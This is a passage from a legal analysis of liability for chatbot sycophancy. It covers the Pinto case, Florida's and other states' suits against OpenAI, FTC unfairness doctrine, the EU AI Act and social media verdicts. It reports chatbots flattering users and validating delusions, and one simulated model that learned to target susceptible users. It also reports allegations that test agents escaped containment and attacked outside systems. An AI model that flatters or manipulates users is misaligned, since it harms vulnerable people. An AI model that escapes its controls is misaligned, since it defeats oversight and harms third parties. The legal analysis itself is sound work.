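The best-known case about a company that weighed safety against cost is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*. In May 1972, Lily Gray's new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured and the Pinto caught fire. Gray died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns.

Ford had put the tank behind the rear axle, with little space to absorb an impact. In one of its own tests, a Pinto that hit a barrier at 21 miles an hour leaked fuel after a bolt head punctured the tank. The jury heard that changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank in crashes at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Evidence also suggested that senior managers knew about the test results when they approved the car.

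In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, about 50 times the compensation. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, about 1.4 times the compensation, and Grimshaw accepted the reduction to avoid a new trial. A California appeals court upheld the judgment in 1981 and described Ford's attitude as "callous indifference to public safety". In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, so the original award would be unlikely to stand today.

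In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected much of the popular story of a memo proving that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to pay for deaths than to fix the Pinto. Ford wrote the memo for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a rule about fuel leaks when cars roll over. The memo was about 12.5 million cars and light trucks, not just Pintos, and did not cover rear-end collisions or lawsuits. In it, Ford compared costs of $137 million, or $11 per vehicle, with $49.5 million in benefits from preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. The value of $200,000 per life came from the regulator. The trial judge kept the memo out of evidence, so it cannot explain the jury's verdict.

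The jury did see another cost document, a 1971 Ford report that recommended delaying fuel tank protection for several models, including the Pinto, from 1974 until 1976 to save $20.9 million. That report is more damaging than the famous memo because it concerned postponing a known remedy for a known weakness to save money.

Schwartz also observed that courts tell companies to balance safety against cost, yet jurors are often appalled to find that a company did so. An AI company that estimates how many people its chatbot's flattery will hurt, and how much reducing the flattery would cost, is making the comparison required under Learned Hand's formula. A record of that estimate should count as evidence of recklessness only if it shows that managers knew the danger was serious and the remedy cheap, and refused the remedy anyway. Punishing companies for the calculation itself might also discourage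 them from making one.

It also matters what the company weighs against a fix. If an engineer recommends holding back a flattering model because a fix would make its medical answers worse, the trade-off is between two groups of users. A recommendation to postpone the fix until next quarter because flattered users come back every day would look much more like Ford's 1971 report.

*Grimshaw* would be somewhat harder to win now, because California's legislature added the requirements of despicable conduct and clear and convincing evidence in 1987, six years after the appeal.

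### Florida's claim against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. According to the ABA Journal, all ten counts except fraudulent misrepresentation name Altman as well as the company. OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint cites a federal children's privacy law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). That decision did not address whether the claims were true.

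The gross negligence count in the Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges that the defendants "were aware, or should have been aware" of the danger. "Should have been aware" is the language of ordinary negligence and would not by itself show conscious disregard. The count does allege conscious disregard elsewhere, and gives two examples. OpenAI allegedly ignored precautions its own scientists recommended, and Altman allegedly pushed GPT-4o out without enough safety review.

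Like Alice Carrier's mother, the state alleges that OpenAI cut months of testing to one week. It adds that the company did so to launch a day before Google, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If true, these facts would help plaintiffs against OpenAI itself, because Altman is an officer. If he consciously disregarded the danger, plaintiffs would not need to show that a team lead was a managing agent.

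But the allegations concern GPT-4o's first release in May 2024, almost a year before the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. They also rely heavily on OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks. Someone who cuts short a test for catastrophic misuse has not necessarily disregarded a known risk that the chatbot will validate a user's delusions. The state would need to show that the staff who asked for more time were worried about something like the harm that followed, or that Altman knew of that danger in another way.

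Some of the complaint's other evidence has the same weakness. The complaint quotes Altman's old remarks about AI ending the world, which show that he took one danger seriously but not that he knew about flattery. OpenAI admitted in a 2023 report that its model might give advice on committing crimes, but that is more relevant to the state's claims about shootings. The state also quotes Altman saying at the TED conference in April 2025 that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low". That quote could help either side. A person who sincerely thinks the stakes are low is not consciously disregarding a serious risk, unless he knows facts that make the risk obvious. By then Altman had received strange emails from ChatGPT users, though he had also asked staff to look into them.

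For now, the state only "reserves the right" to seek punitive damages on this count. Florida normally requires a plaintiff to show the judge some evidence beyond the allegations before claiming punitive damages.

The state asked for a temporary injunction on September 28. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and from letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged. Uthmeier cited Altman's public support for slowing AI development. Such statements may help prove that Altman knew AI was dangerous, but they are odd evidence that he was indifferent to the danger. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports Uthmeier's argument that OpenAI is unable to regulate its own technology properly. Inability also differs from recklessness, which involves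 declining to take a fairly easy precaution. The state could reply that OpenAI could always have waited, but waiting is a more burdensome precaution than improving a model's instructions.

### When is an executive personally liable?

Executives are personally liable for wrongs that they commit, direct or take part in, but running a company is usually not enough to make them liable for what it does. An executive who approved a dangerous feature cannot avoid liability by saying that the company made the decision. Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and overruled the safety staff.

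California law can hold an executive personally liable for tolerating a danger they didn't order. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman whose home had been burgled told her condominium's board that her unit needed better lighting. She installed lights, the board told her to disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her that night. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue the directors personally. Directors can be liable for negligence if they knew, or should have known, that a hazard under their control could injure someone and failed to act. They may, however, reasonably rely on experts and subordinates.

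That rule fits cases where a firm tolerated a model's flattery. It requires only negligence, and it would cover the vice president who read the tester's message and left the model online. A vice president who had reasonably relied on a summary that omitted the warning would have a good defense.

Florida may have trouble bringing Altman before its courts. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the victim of an assault at a Florida convenience store sued the chief executive of the company that ran the 7-Eleven chain. The state's Supreme Court held that Florida courts had no jurisdiction over him, because he lived elsewhere and had acted only in his corporate role. The rule has exceptions for fraud and other intentional misconduct. Altman lives in California, which helps explain why the complaint stresses that he personally took part in deceptive conduct aimed at Floridians.

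Private plaintiffs have also sued Altman. Jane Doe, who alleges that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions, names him in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). She avoids the problem of jurisdiction because she sued in San Francisco, but it may arise with Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, which is addressed to the federal court in Tallahassee.

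### The defense that OpenAI was trying

OpenAI can argue that a company that corrects mistakes, funds research and faces real scientific uncertainty is not consciously disregarding anyone's safety. California precedents give this defense some support.

After a tree hit a power line in 2015 and started a fire that killed two people, victims sought punitive damages from the utility PG&E. An appeals court ruled them out in 2018 because PG&E had a large program for managing trees near its lines, and the program's flaws suggested carelessness rather than conscious disregard. Similarly, a company that tests its AI badly for sycophancy is in a better position to contest punitive damages than one that knows about the danger and does nothing.

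The most helpful precedent for OpenAI on scientific uncertainty is a case about talcum powder. In 2017 a jury ordered Johnson & Johnson and a subsidiary to pay $417 million, including $347 million in punitive damages, to Eva Echeverria, who blamed their powder for her ovarian cancer. The trial judge threw out the award. In 2019 an appeals court agreed that there was not enough evidence of malice, because scientists still disagreed about whether talc caused the disease. But it allowed a new trial on whether the subsidiary had been negligent.

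A company cannot rely on uncertainty that it chose not to resolve. In 2020, a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Monsanto in a case brought by a groundskeeper who blamed its weedkiller for his cancer. The science was disputed in that case too, but a scientist Monsanto had consulted recommended further tests, and the court thought jurors could infer that the company had avoided studying the question properly. The case suggests that courts will ask what an AI company did about its uncertainty.

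OpenAI quickly withdrew the April 2025 update, HH, which is good evidence that it was not indifferent to the flattery in that version. The withdrawal is weaker evidence about GG, the version that OpenAI restored and kept for months. The company's research with clinicians also counts against indifference, but it can also support a finding of recklessness because it gave the company a better idea of how many users might be in danger.

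Nobody has measured how much sycophancy raises the risk of suicide or psychosis. That uncertainty is a stronger defense against the claim that OpenAI should have withdrawn GPT-4o entirely than against the claim that it should have sent sensitive conversations to a safer model sooner. Withdrawal would have taken something valuable from many users, so whether it was justified depends heavily on the size of the risk. Redirecting a small fraction of conversations is much less disruptive, and a company can justify it without knowing the exact risk. Plaintiffs seeking punitive damages would still need to show that a senior person understood the danger before OpenAI announced that safeguard in September 2025.

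## When is the behavior an unfair or deceptive practice?

A government suing over the same flattery does not have to prove what anyone senior at the company understood. American consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive practices, and a company can commit either without meaning to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal version, section 5 of the FTC Act. Injured people cannot sue under that act, but every state has a similar statute, and the states suing OpenAI rely heavily on theirs.

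### A test without intent

Congress wrote the current federal test for unfairness in 1994. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the FTC may call a practice unfair only if:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury; and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The company's motives are not part of this test. That makes sense because the law's main purpose is to stop harmful practices, and a practice hurts people just as much when nobody intended the harm. In the case of the man on the blood thinner, FTC lawyers could prove unfairness without finding the tester's message.

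Knowledge matters again when the FTC seeks money from a company. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of recovering consumers' losses in court. To use the remaining way, the FTC must first win an administrative case and then persuade a judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Leaving flattery in a product might be unfair without being dishonest. The FTC could then order the company to change the product but could not make it pay.

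State law can be harsher. Under the Florida statute at issue in the OpenAI case, a willful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000, and Florida points out in its complaint that "willful" covers a company that should have known its conduct was unfair. A company that never tested for a well-documented problem could therefore face the same maximum penalty as one that ignored its tester. If a judge counted each of a million users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 billion, though the judge could set a far lower penalty.

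### Harm that companies left in place

*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) concerned Qchex, a website that let people create and send checks but did not properly verify that the bank accounts were theirs. Fraudsters used it to draw checks on strangers' accounts. Over about six years, the company froze more than 13,000 user accounts for fraud, after those users had created checks worth more than $400 million. A federal appeals court held that the company had caused the injury, even though it had not written the bad checks. The FTC did not have to prove that the company actually knew of the harm, because it was a predictable consequence of how the company ran the site.

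Many of Qchex's victims had never used it. An agency could argue that the statute also protects people other than the user of a chatbot, such as Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

*FTC v. Amazon* (2016) is closer to the case of a company that tolerates flattery from its AI because users like it. Amazon's app store let children run up real charges inside games, often without a parent entering a password. The store labeled many of these games as free, and Amazon kept a share of each charge. According to the FTC, an Amazon employee called the situation "near house on fire" within weeks of the feature's launch, yet the company took years to fix it fully. Amazon argued that parents could have used parental controls or asked for refunds, and that customers valued uninterrupted play. But parents who downloaded a free game had little reason to look for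 spending controls, and a federal judge ruled for the FTC without a trial.

A company can also be responsible for harm that outsiders inflict. Hackers broke into the computers of the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and, the FTC alleged, stole payment card details from more than 619,000 customers. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court refused to dismiss the case. It reasoned that the criminals' involvement did not excuse Wyndham from liability for foreseeable harm, and that after the second attack the company should have realized its security might fail a cost-benefit test. Plaintiffs could similarly argue that withdrawing HH in April 2025 put OpenAI on notice about flattery in the versions it kept.

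In 2023, the FTC brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of AI facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed or searched innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Nobody had designed the system to accuse innocent people, but the FTC objected that Rite Aid had not tested its accuracy before using it or monitored its errors afterward. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. The case is a good example of tolerated AI behavior but a weak precedent, because Rite Aid settled while disputing the allegations and no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

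An FTC order against flattery would have to be specific. In 2018, an appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory, LabMD, to maintain a reasonable data security program, because the order was too vague about what the laboratory had to do. An order to make a chatbot "less sycophantic" could fail for the same reason. The FTC could more safely require a company to run a particular test before each launch and publish the results.

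### Is leaving flattery in place unfair?

Small losses can count as **substantial injury** if enough people suffer them. In the earlier example, users like the bakery owner together lost $300 million a year. Negligence law would probably not cover those losses, but financial loss is the most common kind of injury in consumer protection cases, and the total is clearly substantial.

A subscription purchase may be the easiest financial injury for a regulator to prove. Florida's complaint describes Allan Brooks, who came to believe during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. The chatbot allegedly told him that he would need a paid plan to develop his theory further, and he upgraded immediately. Whether flattery helped sell him the subscription is a much simpler question than whether it caused his mental health crisis, which is a difficult medical dispute.

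A regulator also has an advantage in proving physical and psychological harm. In the earlier example, flattery caused 5 extra psychotic episodes a year per 100,000 users, too few for any individual plaintiff to win on those figures alone. Across 500 million users, that is 25,000 extra episodes a year. The FTC could rely on that total without identifying which users were harmed. It would still need evidence that flattery raises the risk at all, and that evidence is missing.

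By contrast, flattery that has no further consequences is unlikely to be an unfair practice. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Briefly believing that a bad poem is good is not a substantial injury, even when it happens to a million people.

**Avoidability.** Courts treat an injury as reasonably avoidable if consumers had reason to expect it and a way to avoid it. Someone who does not notice flattery has no reason to expect harm from it. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery is hard to notice, since participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than the less sycophantic one. A setting for franker answers would help only people who already suspected flattery.

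OpenAI's best argument that users could have avoided the harm concerns the subscribers who asked for GPT-4o back in August 2025. They had used GPT-5, preferred the older model and selected it from a menu, so they could probably have avoided its warmth. But they may not have known that the same model was more likely to validate a delusion. Choosing a friendly tone does not mean accepting that danger, just as downloading a free game does not mean agreeing to pay for it. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI had explained the danger next to the menu.

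Florida alleges that the public cannot avoid ChatGPT's harms because OpenAI makes no effort to disclose them. OpenAI can respond by pointing to whatever it has disclosed. The state would do better to argue that users in a crisis cannot protect themselves even when they have seen a warning.

Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on how the regulator defines the practice. Suppose a chatbot gives its users $10 billion in value a year and causes $400 million in harm, $300 million of it from flattery. Removing the flattery would cost $60 million a year, counting both engineering and the pleasure users would lose.

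| Practice that the regulator challenges | Harm from the practice | Benefit lost by ending it | Do the benefits outweigh the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering the chatbot at all | $400 million | $10 billion | Yes |
| Leaving the flattery in place | $300 million | $60 million | No |

Florida sometimes defines the practice too broadly. It alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT's harms outweigh any benefits of using it, which would be very hard to prove for a product with millions of users in the state. Elsewhere it challenges "features that promote compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use". That claim is easier to win, because OpenAI can defend against it only by citing the benefits of those features.

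The narrower comparison is still difficult when the model that flatters users is also a better model, as reportedly happened with GG. A regulator could then challenge only the firm's failure to send sensitive conversations to a more careful model, as in a design-defect claim.

### Safety claims and silence

A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Deception does not require intent or proof that anyone was injured.

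A company must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims before it makes them. The FTC used this rule against DoNotPay, which had advertised its AI service as a robot lawyer. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Similarly, if the company in the invented case that never tested for flattery advertised its chatbot as safe for medical questions, the claim would be deceptive because the company would not know whether it was true.

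Vague promises are harder to challenge as deceptive. OpenAI says that safety is core to its mission, but a court may dismiss that statement as general self-praise, which no reasonable consumer relies on. Florida also quotes OpenAI's more specific assurance that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". A parent could easily rely on that, though OpenAI could argue that "helps" does not promise complete safety.

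A firm's statements about a fix could also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI said users were back on a version "with more balanced behavior", which might have suggested that it had solved the problem. But a deception claim based on that statement would probably be weak, because the description may have been accurate and Altman had publicly complained about GG.

Chatbots also make claims about themselves. When Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was only role-playing, it allegedly told him that it was not and that he was not "hallucinating this". A company is normally responsible for what its sales staff tell customers, even if it told the staff to be honest. Florida applies a related idea to how ChatGPT talks, claiming that first-person pronouns and emotional language falsely represent it as having human characteristics. That theory seems too broad, since most users know that a chatbot is software,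 and "I" is easier to read than the alternatives.

Staying silent about a known danger is usually better classed as unfair than as deceptive. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered tractors that could spray hot fuel when a driver loosened the gas cap. The manufacturer had known of the danger for years without warning owners effectively. Among about 1.3 million tractors, the FTC counted 12 incidents that caused injuries, one of them fatal. It decided that the silence was not deceptive, because buyers had no particular belief about such a rare event that the silence could contradict. It found the silence unfair, however, because the burns were severe, farmers could not guard against a danger they had never heard of, and a warning would have cost little. On the same reasoning, a company that makes no safety claims could be liable if it leaves a rare but serious chatbot behavior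 in place without warning users.

Free speech law gives governments another reason to prefer deception claims. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, but it may give a chatbot's replies some protection. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a dispute over that protection in one of the private cases about the Florida State University shooting. A state can avoid much of this dispute by suing over OpenAI's own advertisements.

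### Warnings before the state suits

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm before and after launch, and what they tell users and parents. The FTC was using its power to study an industry, so it was not accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies usually end in a report, and a similar one on social media and streaming companies lasted from December 2020 to September 2024. Florida's complaint, filed almost nine months after the chatbot inquiry began, cites no findings from it.

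The FTC also became more cautious about AI cases. In December 2025, it canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. The FTC had treated offering the tool as unfair, but now said its complaint had not met the legal requirements. Flattery differs somewhat because the chatbot itself causes the harm, and no customer has to misuse it. Still, the decision suggested that states would have to bring most of the ambitious cases.

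That same month, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test for such outputs before release, let independent auditors publish their findings, and separate safety decisions from revenue decisions. They also warned that the outputs might already violate state law. The letter was not binding, but a company that received it would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know about sycophancy. In Florida, having reason to know is enough to make a violation willful.

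California has specific rules for companion chatbots in SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The statute covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It is unclear whether this includes a general assistant like ChatGPT. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must maintain and publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

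SB 243 does little about flattery. An earlier draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision. A company could give every reminder on time, refer every suicidal user to a crisis line, and still leave a model online that praises people for giving up their medicine. The statute is most useful when a company has skipped a required step, because a plaintiff then need not argue about what reasonable care would have involved.

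### How the states describe OpenAI's conduct

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Florida sues OpenAI over safety concerns* (2026). EPIC, a privacy organization, welcomed the suit in its commentary *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* as an example of its long-standing position that "No law has an AI exemption".

The state calls sycophancy a "feature" that OpenAI designed to draw users into longer conversations, and so to gain more training data and sell more subscriptions. Its evidence of that purpose is thin, because neither of the two findings it cites shows why the model behaved as it did. The first is a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio does not show how often "no" was the right answer. The second comes from a former OpenAI safety researcher,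 who found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. These figures are more revealing because his theory was wrong, but they come from one man's conversations.

Florida may not need to prove the purpose. It accuses OpenAI of "designing, offering, and maintaining" a dangerous product, and a company can maintain a harmful behavior that it never designed. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the attorney general accuses the company of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The unfairness counts in the complaint require less, because they allege that OpenAI "knew or should have known" its practices were unfair.

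The state also relies on two tests for unfairness. One is the three-part federal test, which a Florida appeals court adopted in 2014. The other, from a 2003 Florida Supreme Court decision, covers practices that offend public policy and are immoral, oppressive or substantially injurious. Under the older test, evidence of bad motives could make a practice look worse, so the allegations about design may help the state even where the law does not require them.

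Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and Arizona titled its announcement *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. They allege that OpenAI created a false impression of safety through, among other things, an unkept promise to devote more computing power to safety research and an age rating of 12 or 13 for its app.

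In these suits, the states cite sycophancy and ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion as supporting evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Bernard and Hendrix note that this argument closely resembles the claims that Meta settled in August 2026. Even if a jury decides that the flattery was an accident, the states can still win by proving that OpenAI called the product safe when it had reason to know otherwise.

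California's suit, filed in November, is about a different behavior. During internal testing in July 2026, experimental AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked another company's computer systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed some safeguards for such tests while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation.

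The table compares the allegations in the three groups of suits.

| | Florida | Eight states | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Sycophancy, prolonging conversations, dangerous advice | Similar, with sycophancy as supporting evidence | Attacks by AI agents during testing |
| Design | OpenAI built sycophancy in to keep people talking | OpenAI used sycophancy to manipulate users | OpenAI chose to test dangerous models with weak safeguards |
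| Knowledge | OpenAI knew, or should have known, of the dangers | Whistleblowers and other insiders had raised concerns | OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, and the attack was foreseeable |
| Neglect | Too little testing, no adequate warnings or age checks | Too little testing between releases | OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped |

California's account comes closest to describing tolerated behavior because it does not depend on OpenAI having wanted the attack. The phrase "ignored or missed" covers both the manager who read the warning and the company that never looked. California's unfair competition statute makes a company liable in either case and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

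### OpenAI's replies and the rulings so far

OpenAI responded to Florida's original suit by defending its safety mechanisms, according to Semafor. After the state asked for an injunction in September, spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Walker and Lotz that the company wants to work with states on policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". This position has some merit, because if every leading chatbot flatters people, an order against OpenAI alone might mostly move users to its competitors. But a state has to sue some company first, and a company cannot defend an unfair practice by showing that others do the same thing.

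Besides the limits on new models and on prolonging conversations, Florida's motion asks the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language, Stan reports. The state's lawyers call it a rare case in which the defendants have endorsed the injunction, writing that "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast". But Altman's support for slowing AI development is not an endorsement of the injunction, because an executive can favor rules for every company without agreeing that a Florida judge should impose them on one.

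Much of the new evidence in the motion also concerns AI agents that broke into outside systems, including the incident behind California's suit. This evidence supports a claim that OpenAI overstated how well it controls its models. It does very little to show whether ChatGPT flatters teenagers or whether first-person language harms them. Walker and Lotz add that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as the latest event in the case and describes it as still under deliberation.

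The main ruling so far sent Florida's case against OpenAI back from federal to state court. The judge held that a federal court does not have jurisdiction over state consumer claims merely because they rest on a violation of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling makes it easier for states to base claims on federal standards without ending up in federal court, but it also means that judges in several states may reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

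### Why the states add public nuisance

Florida and California both call OpenAI a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. Classic examples are a blocked highway and a factory that pollutes the air.

A nuisance claim appeals to states because a court can order the defendant to abate the nuisance, by removing the danger or paying for its removal, and the state does not have to prove each victim's injury separately. Florida wants an order to end the harm and money for the costs it says ChatGPT has imposed on the state. Nuisance law can also protect people who never bought or used the product, which matters in California's case because the owners of the systems that the agents attacked had not relied on any advertisement for ChatGPT.

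States have had mixed results with nuisance claims over products. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld much of a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, and the companies eventually paid $305 million. The court looked for evidence that each company had actually known of the hazard, so constructive knowledge might not be enough for a similar claim about a chatbot. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product.

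One of the Oklahoma court's reasons was that a manufacturer no longer controls its product after selling it. That reasoning doesn't fit a chatbot that its maker still runs and can change for every user, so a court could order OpenAI to abate the harm directly.

Other objections to using public nuisance law are stronger. A chatbot that flatters a man about his medication injures him in a private conversation. Thousands of such injuries are serious, but they do not obviously interfere with a right that the public shares. If every widespread private injury counted as a public nuisance, states could avoid the ordinary requirements of product liability, such as proof of a defect. Florida comes close to this by defining a nuisance as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health, a definition that could cover fast food. Judges might also have to supervise the design of a complicated product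 for years.

California has a better case for using the doctrine. An attack on widely used computer systems can disrupt many people at once, much as a blocked road does, and the people affected have no contract with OpenAI. The state must still show that the danger continues, so the alleged 80 losses of control matter more to the nuisance claim than one major attack.

### The European ban on manipulation

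Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) applies to AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

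Because the rule includes the word "effect," a company can break it without intending to distort anyone's behavior. The act's preamble confirms that nobody has to intend significant harm. But "purposefully" describes the technique, so on a strict reading the rule would cover a company that ordered flattery but not one that tolerated flattery its model had learned by accident.

The European Commission took a broader view in its February 2025 guidelines, which say that a system can use manipulative techniques even if its provider did not intend this, for example because the system learned them from training data or learned to exploit human feedback. That describes the origin of sycophancy fairly well. But the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may read "purposefully" more literally. A company that knew about the technique and kept the model online would find it harder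 to use that word as a defense than one that had just discovered the problem.

Article 5(1)(b) may apply more readily to flattery that a firm tolerated. It does not contain the word "purposefully", and it bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, with the objective or effect of distorting their behavior and causing significant harm. A regulator could use it against a chatbot that validates the delusions of people with a psychiatric disability, but would have to show that the system exploited the disability. A model that flatters everyone equally might harm vulnerable people most without exploiting their vulnerability. The model in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which learned to recognize susceptible users and treat them differently, would violate the article much more clearly.

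Both bans require more harm than American unfairness law does. If a million users each lose $10 to a flattering sales pitch, the FTC could count the total as a substantial injury, but a European regulator would have to show that a $10 loss significantly harms anyone. The preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time, which could cover a delusion that grows over months of conversation. For smaller losses, European authorities would have to use ordinary consumer law, which prohibits unfair commercial practices without requiring significant harm.

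## What do the social media cases show about harm from engagement?

No jury has yet decided whether an AI company must pay for harmful behavior that its model learned in training, but in March 2026 juries in Los Angeles and Santa Fe considered a similar problem in social media. Companies had tuned their software to increase use, young users allegedly came to harm, and the companies denied wanting to harm them.

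Instagram, which Meta owns, uses a ranking system that predicts how each user will respond to posts and accounts and recommends those that seem most likely to get a response. Engineers set the goal, and the system learns from users' behavior how to reach it. The goal therefore works much like a chatbot's reward signal, and pursuing it can have results that nobody wanted.

The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes how Instagram recommended more children to users who followed children's accounts. In June 2019, Meta found in an internal test that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them, were teenagers. Meta replied, in PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, that it designs its apps to connect friends and family, "not to try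 to connect predators". That is surely true, but a company that learns of such recommendations and leaves them in place is tolerating them.

Features such as infinite scroll and autoplay match sycophancy less closely, because engineers built them by hand. The dispute is over whether the companies wanted compulsive use or just a convenient app.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Kaley, whom court papers call K.G.M., started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She was 20 when her case against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, became the first of thousands in the coordinated California litigation to reach a jury. It was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the other cases are worth. The jurors in Judge Carolyn Kuhl's court considered claims of negligence and failure to warn.

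On March 25, 10 of the 12 jurors found that the companies were negligent and substantially contributed to Kaley's mental health problems, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% of each.

The punitive award is more instructive for AI companies because California does not require an intent to injure for punitive damages. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that the company does not design its platforms to maximize time spent, and its lawyer argued that it was not trying to harm users. But when Kuhl upheld the verdict in June, she found substantial evidence that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for young users. The quotation comes from *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M.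 Verdict* (2026), a press release from Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents Kaley.

Kaley's lawyers showed the jury internal growth targets, including YouTube's goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI could use its memo on daily ChatGPT users in a similar way, but they would also need to show that senior people knew how the extra use was hurting users.

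The verdict also suggests that a plaintiff with a difficult personal history can still prove causation. The companies pointed to alleged abuse by Kaley's mother, her father's departure when she was 3 and her lack of an addiction diagnosis, but the jury accepted that social media could be a substantial factor alongside other causes. OpenAI makes a similar argument about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, and another jury could weigh such evidence differently.

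The second bellwether case went better for Meta. In July, days before jury selection, a Florida boy known as R.K.C. dropped his claims against the company without receiving any money from it, although he had settled with Google, TikTok and Snap. Meta said he had averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. In Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), the litigator Jessica Nall explains that a plaintiff who used the apps so little has trouble blaming infinite scroll. Such a plaintiff may have to blame harmful posts instead, which gives the company a stronger legal defense.

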